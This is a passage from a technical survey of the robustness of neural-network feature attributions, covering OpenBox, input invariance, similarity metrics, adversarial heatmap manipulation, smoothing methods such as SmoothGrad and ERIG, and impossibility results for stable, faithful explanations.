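They tested six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets about credit, bail and income, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did best on average, by 12.7 percent. This is roughly what one would expect, since the noisy copies of two close inputs largely overlap. For every method the median was lowest on the input version, but we can infer little about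 the methods from this because the denominators are in different units.

### Inputs in the same linear region

Under a stricter definition of "nearby", which takes account of units that switch on or off, two inputs are close only if they lie in the same linear region. The network applies the same linear function to two such inputs, so an explanation that reports this function will be identical for both.

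Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compute that function with a method called OpenBox. For a given input, OpenBox first records which units are active. An active ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0, so each layer reduces to a matrix multiplication and an added constant. Combining the layers gives

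$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{W} x + \hat{b}\big),$$

where softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The row of $\hat{W}$ for a class is the explanation. Each unit's state corresponds to a linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern of active units form a convex region with flat sides.

OpenBox returns the gradient of the logit and the offset. For the three-unit network, which has no softmax, the explanation is $(1, 1)$ with offset 0 below the border and $(0, 0)$ with offset 1 above it. OpenBox also returns the coefficients of the inequalities that define the region. These are useful at $(1, 0.5)$, where the gradient is zero although both inputs matter. The inequality $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ shows that they matter, because their sum places the point in the flat region.

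OpenBox needs the network's weights. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, recover the same linear function from predictions alone, for models that users can only query over the internet. Within one region, the probabilities of two classes $c$ and $c'$ satisfy

$$\ln \frac{y_c}{y_{c'}} = D_{c,c'}^{\top} x + B_{c,c'}.$$

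With $d$ features there are $d + 1$ unknowns. Querying $d + 1$ points would give a solution even if the points were in different regions, so their method, OpenAPI, queries $d + 2$. With the extra equation, the system has a solution with probability zero if the points have different linear functions. OpenAPI samples the points from a cube around the input, and if there is no solution, it halves the side of the cube and tries again. It then averages $D_{c,c'}$ over the other classes to get the explanation for class $c$.

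Both teams tested agreement by comparing each test image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other. Chu and colleagues used small pictures of clothing in two tasks, distinguishing ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half of the 600 sampled images in each task, and LIME scored much lower than OpenBox. Cong and colleagues found higher agreement for OpenAPI than for plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients or LIME. OpenAPI also returns a gradient, but plain gradients agreed less, probably because that baseline differentiated the predicted probability, which the softmax makes nonlinear within a region.

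The guarantee is less useful when the regions are small. Chu and colleagues' clothing networks had just ten hidden units, and OpenBox found 78 regions in one and 23 in the other. Each task had 8,000 training images, so the regions held more than 100 images on average, yet half of the nearest neighbours still had different explanations.

On Cong and colleagues' network, which had 484 hidden units, OpenAPI took about ten rounds on average to find a cube whose sampled points all lay in the same region. The cube starts with a side of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and by then its side was about 0.002. One grey level in an ordinary digital image is 0.004 on that scale, so a change too small to store in the image file can cross a border between regions. For a network of this size, the guarantee therefore covers few pairs of real images.

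Training can enlarge the regions. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative and sparse, the number of regions fell from 78 to 3 in one case and from 23 to 18 in the other, with almost no loss of test accuracy. But exact agreement inside each region doesn't limit how much explanations can differ between two inputs on opposite sides of a border, however close those inputs are.

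### Different inputs, identical activations

Inputs can also be far apart and produce exactly the same activations. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, add a constant vector $m$ to every input and change the first layer's constants to compensate:

$$w^{\top}(x + m) + \big(b - w^{\top} m\big) = w^{\top} x + b.$$

All later activations, the output and the gradient stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should also stay the same, and they call this requirement input invariance.

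Adding 1 to both inputs of the three-unit network turns $(0.3, 0.4)$ into $(1.3, 1.4)$. The compensated network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3),$$

which is still 0.7, and the gradient is still $(1, 1)$. But gradient times input is now $(1.3, 1.4)$, which sums to 2.7.

Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one network and from $-1$ to 0 in the other. Gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a black image, because black is the lowest pixel value and shifts with the data. They then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift. The black baseline was still uniform, so the heatmap showed the checkerboard. They also constructed a shift that made the heatmap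 for a digit show a hand-drawn cat.

For integrated gradients, this depends on the baseline. A baseline of $(0, 0)$ in the shifted network corresponds to $(-1, -1)$ in the original, so the two calculations compare the input with different reference points. At $(1, 0.5)$, which the shift turns into $(2, 1.5)$, the scores change from $2/3$ and $1/3$ to $5/7$ and $2/7$. If the baseline moves to $(1, 1)$ along with the data, they return to $2/3$ and $1/3$. The same correction works for the checkerboard and the cat if we add the pattern to the baseline too. Implementation invariance does not determine whether the explanations should agree, because the two networks are different functions of their inputs.

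Gradient times input has a more serious problem because its formula fixes the baseline at zero. If its score is read as the effect of setting the input to zero, it predicts that the shifted network's output will fall by 2.7, but the output falls by only 0.7. With either method, a user who doesn't know how the data were encoded may wrongly take zero to mean "absent". Normalising the data can undo a known shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations would still cause problems. Their result shows that identical activations justify identical scores only if the baselines also correspond.

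### How far apart are two explanations?

Even with a good definition of "nearby", whether two explanations agree depends on how one compares them. Between $(0.5, 0.49)$ and $(0.5, 0.51)$, the scores from integrated gradients move by a Euclidean distance of only 0.016, and their cosine similarity is almost 1. Yet the most important feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so the rankings disagree completely. Cosine similarity, by contrast, can miss a large difference because it ignores the overall size of the scores. It is 1 for the scores $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$, although by completeness they belong to outputs of 0.3 and 0.6.

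For images, many researchers compare two heatmaps by their top-$k$ intersection, $|S \cap T| / k$, where $S$ and $T$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in each. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that this measure makes explanations look more fragile than they are. If a heatmap highlights a thin vertical line and the line moves one pixel to the right, the intersection falls to zero, though a viewer would hardly notice the change.

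Their replacement counts near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel in a square window of side $2w + 1$ around some pixel of $S$. The locality-aware scores are

$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

With $w = 1$, both equal 1 for the shifted line. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores. They also propose choosing the top pixels so that no two are close together, because the highest scores often cluster in one part of an object.

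These changes make a large difference. For one photograph of a flower and a copy altered to disturb its heatmap, the plain intersection was 0.14. Windows with $w = 2$ raised the two scores to 0.40 and 0.62, and spreading out the top pixels raised them to 0.95 and 0.93.

Some of that rise is automatic, since a larger window can never lower the score. Spreading out the pixels makes the effect stronger. For example, suppose 1,000 pixels are selected with $w = 3$ on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks. Their windows cover about a third of the image even when the pixels are packed as tightly as the spacing rule permits, and could cover nearly all of it when well separated. Two unrelated heatmaps could therefore score anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so a high score needs to be compared with the score expected by chance.

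Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people and reported that 70 percent of responses agreed with the locality-aware measure and 30 percent with the plain one. But they counted a response as agreeing with the locality-aware measure if the person found the two maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the map of the altered image. The survey is therefore weak support for the measure, and it concerns what looks similar to people. Locality also has no obvious meaning for a table, where adjacent columns may be unrelated.

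### Similar outputs and matching sensitivities

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, return to the choice of inputs. They want to measure the attribution method separately from the model, and argue that visually similar images can't do this because a model may treat them very differently. In one of their examples, small uniform noise caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and slightly more noise raised this to 85 percent. They therefore define the inputs similar to $x$ as

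$$\big\{\, x' : |F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta, \ \|x - x'\|_2 \le \eta \,\big\},$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. Their measure is the average Euclidean distance between the explanation of $x$ and those of such inputs. To find the inputs, they train a separate image generator for each $x$, which produces variants that resemble it and keep its predicted class.

Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained model for each of three image datasets. An older measure based on close training images ranked the methods differently for the two models. For example, on one dataset it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods the same for both models, which they take as a sign that it measures the method and not the model.

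Another possible explanation for the fixed order is that the new measure uses absolute distances, so a method whose scores are always small will look robust on any model. Agarwal and colleagues used relative changes to avoid this. The definition of similar outputs is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5, and a fall of 5 in one logit, with the others fixed, divides the odds of that class against any other by about 148.

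SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last for fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input showed the reverse pattern. The fidelity test checks whether the summed scores of a set of pixels track the fall in the logit when a baseline replaces those pixels. Part of the pattern may come from the test itself, since it treats scores as contributions, while SmoothGrad averages gradients, which are rates of change.

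Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, does without a definition of "nearby". Tan's requirement is that the features whose removal changes the prediction should also be those whose removal changes the explanation. The test divides an image into small patches and creates thousands of copies $x_i$ with random patches removed. With $M_{ik} = 1$ if copy $i$ keeps patch $k$ and 0 otherwise, each patch gets two totals:

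$$S^{\text{pred}}_k = \sum_i \big(1 - |f(x) - f(x_i)|\big) M_{ik}, \qquad S^{\text{expl}}_k = \sum_i \rho\big(e(x), e(x_i)\big) M_{ik}.$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in its prediction and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A patch has a high total if the prediction, or the explanation, tends to persist when that patch is present. The final score is the rank correlation between the two lists of totals. Tan applies the same procedure to the model's weights, removing groups of them at random.

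Integrated gradients behave as Tan requires at $(1, 0.5)$ in the three-unit network. Removing $x_1$ halves the output and reverses the order of the scores, from $(2/3, 1/3)$ to $(0, 1/2)$. Removing $x_2$ changes neither the output nor the order.

This requirement handles "not great" well, because it requires the explanation to change when the prediction does. But an explanation that merely encodes the prediction, like the highlighted comma or full stop, also changes whenever the predicted class does. The copies may also be unlike anything in the training data, as in the pixel-altering tests that Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned.

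## How much do explanations of nearby inputs differ, and why?

If the input to the three-unit network moves from $(0.49, 0.50)$ to $(0.51, 0.50)$, the output rises only from 0.99 to 1.00, but the gradient falls from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros change only slightly, from $(0.49, 0.50)$ to about $(0.505, 0.495)$, because only the last 1 percent of the line from the baseline to the second input lies in the flat region.

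In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over $B$ points on the line. For a gradient that changes smoothly along the line, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, bound the resulting error by

$$\frac{M\,\|x - x'\|^2}{2B},$$

where $M$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. A gradient that jumps has no finite $M$, and a coarse sum lets part of the jump back in. With $B = 10$, the tenth point is the input itself. At $(0.49, 0.50)$ all ten points have the gradient $(1, 1)$, so the scores are exact. At $(0.51, 0.50)$ the tenth point has a gradient of zero, and the scores come out as $(0.459, 0.450)$. The explanation then moves almost four times as far between the two inputs as the exact one does.

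### Why gradients change so quickly

The three-unit network has one border, but the number of borders can double with every layer. Two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, because $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac{1}{2})$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Applying the fold twice gives four linear pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024. The gradient of the resulting 20-unit network switches between 1,024 and $-1{,}024$ about every 0.001, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

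Trained networks need not be this extreme, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) described a similar effect. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) summarises the finding: gradients come to resemble white noise as a network gets deeper. In that case, the gradient at one input is little help in predicting the gradient at a nearby input.

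For smooth networks, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, estimate the change from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient never changes. For a model with a single nonlinear step, $f(x) = q(w^\top x)$, each feature's score changes by the proportion

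$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}.$$

If every feature moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, this equals $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. Many imperceptible changes can thus add up to about $55\epsilon$ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and $388\epsilon$ for one of 224 by 224. Ghorbani and colleagues did find explanations of small images harder to disturb than explanations of large ones, though they also used a different network for each size.

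This simple model explains the size of the change but not its pattern. Every feature's attribution changes by the same proportion, so the heatmap gets brighter or darker without highlighting anything new. The pattern can change only if the network has several units with different weights, because a small step can then alter how much each contributes to the gradient.

### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the problem geometrically. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient a long way, the surface must bend sharply. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore study networks with a smooth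 substitute for ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which is close to ReLU when $\beta$ is large and rounds off its corner when $\beta$ is small. With $n(x)$ for the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that two inputs on the same surface satisfy

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(x, x') \le \beta\, C\, d_g(x, x').$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The first inequality holds because the gradient's direction can't turn faster than the surface bends. Two very similar inputs can still have very different explanations if the surface bends sharply or if the path along it is much longer than the straight line between them.

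The theorem doesn't cover the jump in the three-unit network, because it compares inputs with equal outputs and assumes that the gradient never gets too short. Below the border, the surfaces of equal output are straight lines and the gradient's direction is constant. Above the border, the gradient is zero, so it has no direction.

### The first experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated their Lipschitz ratio by searching within 0.1 of each test point. They limited the search to 200 explanations per point, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. On a toy dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, random noise hardly affected the predicted probability but changed the explanations, sometimes drastically for LIME and occlusion. For a photograph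 of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly indistinguishable copy with almost the same predicted probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308) but a very different gradient map.

They concluded that methods that alter the input are less stable than methods based on gradients. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP can't explain this, since a shorter search tends to find smaller ratios. But both methods also rely on random sampling, so some of the measured change may come from variation between runs rather than from the change in input. Also, most of the experiments on tabular data used a random forest, whose output jumps whenever a feature crosses one of its thresholds, and a complete attribution has to jump with it.

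Ghorbani and colleagues set out to change the explanation while keeping the predicted class. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and altered each one in up to 300 small steps,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved from the original. In one version, $D$ rises as the originally most important pixels lose their scores. In another, it is the distance that the heatmap's centre of mass has moved, and in a third it is the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere and give the search no direction, so the attack used softplus to find the altered image and then tested it on the original network.

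The attack could move the emphasis of a heatmap from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Even when every pixel value moved up or down at random by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average. This was true of gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. Two unrelated maps of this size would overlap by about 2 percent. But random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so some of the lost overlap probably reflects small shifts that Kamath and colleagues' locality-aware measure does not penalize. Deliberate attacks were far more effective than random changes, and integrated gradients was the most robust to them.

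Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. They minimised

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target, $g$ the network's outputs and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered image. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second keeps the outputs where they were. For each of six attribution methods they attacked 100 images. All of the images kept their class, the median change in the outputs was around 0.001, and the explanations closely resembled the targets. A photograph of a dog could receive the heatmap of a cat, or one that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

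Neither attack shows that the methods miscalculate. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and they attribute the difference between the explanations to the network.

### What smoothing explains

The bound on curvature suggests a remedy that Dombrowski and colleagues call $\beta$-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with a softplus when computing the explanation but keeps the original network for predictions. As they lowered $\beta$, the manipulated heatmaps returned to the originals. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly, but that is considerably harder.

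On the three-unit network with $\beta = 10$, the gradient moves from about $(0.52, 0.52)$ to $(0.47, 0.47)$ between the two inputs, instead of from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. With $\beta = 1$ it stays near $(0.12, 0.12)$. But smoothing changes the function the network computes. With $\beta = 1$, the output at $(0.49, 0.50)$ is 1.25 instead of 0.99.

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. If the noise $\varepsilon$ has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over infinitely many copies is

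$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x), \qquad f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of $f_\sigma$, the network's average output over noisy copies of the input, rather than the gradient of $f$. In the three-unit network, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ for copies below the border and $(0, 0)$ for copies above it, so each score is the share of copies below the border. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this share is 53 percent at $(0.49, 0.50)$ and 47 percent at $(0.51, 0.50)$. Unlike $f$, $f_\sigma$ has no flat region near the border, and its value at $(0.49, 0.50)$ is 0.94.

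SmoothGrad's results are close to those of softplus with $\beta = 10$. Dombrowski and colleagues explain this for a single ReLU unit by proving that averaging its gradient over noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus. For deeper networks, they only observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad is slower because it typically needs 10 to 50 gradients, while $\beta$-smoothing needs one.

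*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz, with a constant proportional to the network's largest gradient and inversely proportional to $\sigma$. The constant doesn't depend on the number of features, so smoothing counteracts the accumulation of tiny changes that Ghorbani and colleagues describe. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes $f_\sigma$ differ more from $f$.

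Training a smoother network avoids this mismatch, because the explanation and the prediction then come from the same function. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made explanations steadier under random noise by combining softplus units with penalties on large weights and on the Hessian. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that softplus adds an offset that grows without limit as more layers are stacked. One application maps 0 to $\log(2)/\beta$, and $n$ applications map it to $\log(n + 1)/\beta$. The paper proposes a "centered softplus" that corrects this offset, and its training method also adjusts $\beta$ in each layer and penalises large values of $\beta$.

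### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent image networks have the same problem. Choi and colleagues repeated the label-preserving attack on six of them, including two transformers, with changes of at most 8 on the 255-point scale. With integrated gradients, only 15 to 26 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.01 to 0.14. The published results for two of the networks are identical in every entry, probably because of a copying error, but these ranges don't depend on them.

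Choi and colleagues' own method, UNI, keeps the formula for integrated gradients but chooses a new baseline for each image. It changes the network's weights by one step in the direction that makes the network worse at classifying the image. It then searches for a slightly altered image on which the original network gives the same outputs as the changed network, and uses that image as the baseline. With UNI, 35 to 41 percent of the top pixels remained top pixels, and the rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.32. Choi and colleagues attribute these results to the short path from baseline to input, along which the gradient changes less. However, because the baseline depends on the input, the scores of two similar images are no longer measured against the same baseline.

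Myana and colleagues keep a fixed baseline and change how the method divides up the output. Their method, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG), follows the line from the baseline in small steps. At each step it takes the change in the output, $\delta f$, and gives feature $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for that feature. These are the most even shares possible (those with the highest entropy) that still give a required amount of weight to features with large gradients. A high temperature $\tau$ makes them nearly equal, and a low one gives almost everything to the feature with the largest gradient. The shares sum to 1 at every step, so ERIG satisfies completeness.

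When the input changes slightly, the scores change because the output changes by different amounts along the path and because the shares change. Myana and colleagues prove that their bound on the effect of the shares shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, while their bound on the effect of the output changes doesn't depend on $\tau$. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

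The stability test used 100 ImageNet photographs, with 50 randomly altered copies of each. "Maximum change" in the table is the largest distance between the explanations of a photograph and one of its copies. "Relative change" is a variant of Agarwal and colleagues' relative input stability. Lower values of both mean more stable explanations.

| Network | Maximum change: integrated gradients | Maximum change: ERIG | Relative change: integrated gradients | Relative change: SmoothGrad | Relative change: ERIG |
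|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 0.00009 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 0.00007 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 0.00010 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.00030 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 0.00007 | 134.2 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.00004 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 0.8 |

ERIG is between about 1,600 and 16,000 times as stable as integrated gradients when measured by maximum change, but only 4 to 84 times as stable when measured by relative change. Most of its advantage in maximum change therefore comes from its scores being smaller. An explainer that ignored the gradient and gave every colour value in a 224 by 224 image an equal share of the output would also do very well on maximum change. If the output changed by 0.1, its explanation would move by a distance of less than 0.0003.

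On the three-unit network, ERIG behaves exactly like that explainer. The output rises only where the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the two features always get equal shares. At $(0.9, 0.05)$ the scores are $(0.475, 0.475)$, while integrated gradients give $(0.9, 0.05)$. ERIG does not weight the shares by how far each feature has moved from its baseline. Even a feature that has no effect on the output gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. On the photographs, ERIG did about as well as the best rival methods on tests of whether its highest-ranked pixels mattered to the prediction, so its rankings there still carry information about the model.

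SmoothGrad is less reliably stable than its reputation suggests. Measured by relative change, its explanations varied less than those of integrated gradients on four of the six networks, but more than three times as much on ResNet101.

### Running the explainer again

Explanations can also differ when the input stays the same. With 50 noisy copies, each SmoothGrad score on the three-unit network has a standard error of about 0.07, so two runs at $(0.49, 0.50)$ typically differ by about 0.1. Moving to $(0.51, 0.50)$ changes the expected score by only 0.06, so a stability test that draws new noise for each input would mostly measure the noise. Using the same noise for both inputs, or many more copies, largely fixes this. The jump in the plain gradient would remain however many times the calculation was repeated.

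Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study this kind of variation by running each explainer 50 times on the same input. Each feature then has a distribution of scores instead of a single one. They measure how well two features' distributions $p$ and $q$ separate by

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(z), q(z))\, dz}{\int \max(p(z), q(z))\, dz},$$

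which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, $d$ is about 0.81. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

One stability comparison used 50 records from each of four datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every record in two datasets, 96 percent in the third and 74 percent in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP returned practically the same scores every time. DiCE, which relies on random perturbations, was often no better than random scores.

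This measure depends on the model as well as the explainer. If two features are equally important, as at $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the three-unit network, no amount of sampling will separate them. The measure also doesn't capture how explanations change with the input. The plain gradient, for example, is the same on every run, even if it changes sharply between neighbouring inputs.

The word "stability" is confusing here because Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, also use it for variation between runs. They take the set of top features from the average scores and count how many runs reproduce it. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the odds that a run reproduces the set, minus the logarithm of the prior odds. With three top features and no prior knowledge, the prior probability is 1/8. If 40 of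 50 runs reproduce the set, the weight is $\log 4 + \log 7 \approx 3.3$, and it grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears.

### Training the model again

A third kind of variation comes from retraining. Suppose a second training run produces the function $\min(1.02, x_1 + x_2)$. Its outputs differ from the original network's by at most 0.02, but its border has moved, so its gradient at $(0.51, 0.50)$ is $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$.

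Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measure this by dividing the training data into five parts and training five models, each on four of the parts. For each image, they compare the explanation from the model that never trained on it with the explanations from the others. The distance $\delta$ between two explanations is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. Their first measure, MeGe, covers pairs of models that both classify the image correctly:

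$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{average } \delta}.$$

A high value means that the explanations change little when the model is retrained. Since $\delta$ can't exceed 1, MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but some published values are lower, including 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. Those values must come from a different distance or scale.

The second measure, ReCo, tests whether models that disagree also have different explanations. This resembles strict consistency, applied to two models on one input instead of one model on two inputs. ReCo is based on the threshold that best separates two sets of distances: those between the explanations of two correct models, and those between the explanations of a correct and an incorrect model. It equals 1 for perfect separation and is close to 0 for none. Fel and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs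 never change by more than their inputs do, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy.

| Method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

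The methods that differentiate with respect to the pixels gained most from the 1-Lipschitz constraint. RISE instead scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, and the two versions of Grad-CAM use activations and gradients from a late layer. The reason for the larger gain is not obvious, because the constraint limits the size of the gradient but not how abruptly it changes. For example, ten folds followed by a division by 1,024 make a 1-Lipschitz function whose gradient still flips between 1 and $-1$ about every 0.001.

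Low agreement between explanations of retrained models is weak evidence against an explanation method, because two models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of an image. Faithful explanations of those models should then differ.

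## Can an attribution be stable and still be faithful?

An explainer that gives every feature of every input a score of 1 is perfectly stable. Its Lipschitz ratio is zero for any model, because its scores don't depend on the input or the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising only sensitivity to the input leads to a trivial, constant explanation like this.

Stability between runs is open to the same objection. Conti and colleagues measure whether the scores of the top features stay apart over repeated runs, and they acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can reach the measure's maximum. For example, an explainer that always returns 3, 2 and 1 for the three columns of a table separates them perfectly.

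Stability is therefore useful only alongside a requirement that connects the scores to the model. The two don't always conflict. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an experiment on handwritten digits increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, the explanations became less and less sensitive to the input, while their infidelity first fell and then rose. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input.

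The three-unit network shows why some smoothing can help. Suppose the inputs start at $(0.49, 0.50)$ and are equally likely to both rise or both fall by 0.1. The output then rises by 0.01 or falls by 0.2, respectively. The change predicted from the scores is the sum of each score times the change in its input.

| Scores at $(0.49, 0.50)$ | Predicted change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1 and 1 | 0.2 up or down | 0.018 |
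| SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$: 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.106 up or down | 0.009 |
| Constant: 0 and 0 | none | 0.020 |

For a very small change to the input, the plain gradient is exact and SmoothGrad is wrong. Whether smoothing makes scores more faithful or less therefore depends on the size of the change they are meant to describe.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother heatmaps by creating a surrogate for the model. They measure the resulting distortion as an "explanation gap". *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) defines separate losses for faithfulness and robustness, to balance for each task. Its robustness loss compares the explanations of different inputs, so optimising the explanation of one input requires choosing explanations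 for many others.

These are matters of degree, but several theorems prove that certain properties cannot always hold together. What the theorems rule out depends heavily on their definitions.

### One list for both slopes and offsets

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) considers piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks. In each linear region, such a model computes $w^\top x + b$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ specific to that region. The paper's stability requirement, "weak dependence", requires the scores $S(x)$ to depend only on the region's $w$ and $b$, so all inputs in one region get identical scores. The gradient meets this requirement.

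Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one. The scores need not sum to anything. There only has to be some function $\Phi$, the same for every model, that recovers the output from the scores and the input:

$$\Phi\big(S(x), x\big) = f(x).$$

A second version recovers $f(x) - f(x')$ from the input, the baseline $x'$ and the scores of both.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no list of scores can in general be both complete and weakly dependent. A linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters, the weights and the offset, but there are only $d$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores. Since the scores stay constant across the region, $\Phi$ would have to return the outputs of both functions at every point in it, which is impossible. (The counting step tacitly assumes that the scores vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise one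 could hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read such a score.)

For example, changing the constant in the third unit from 1 to 1.2 gives a network that computes $\min(1.2, x_1 + x_2)$. At $(0.9, 0.8)$ the old network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 1.2, but the gradient is $(0, 0)$ in both, so no rule that uses only the gradient and the input can recover both outputs.

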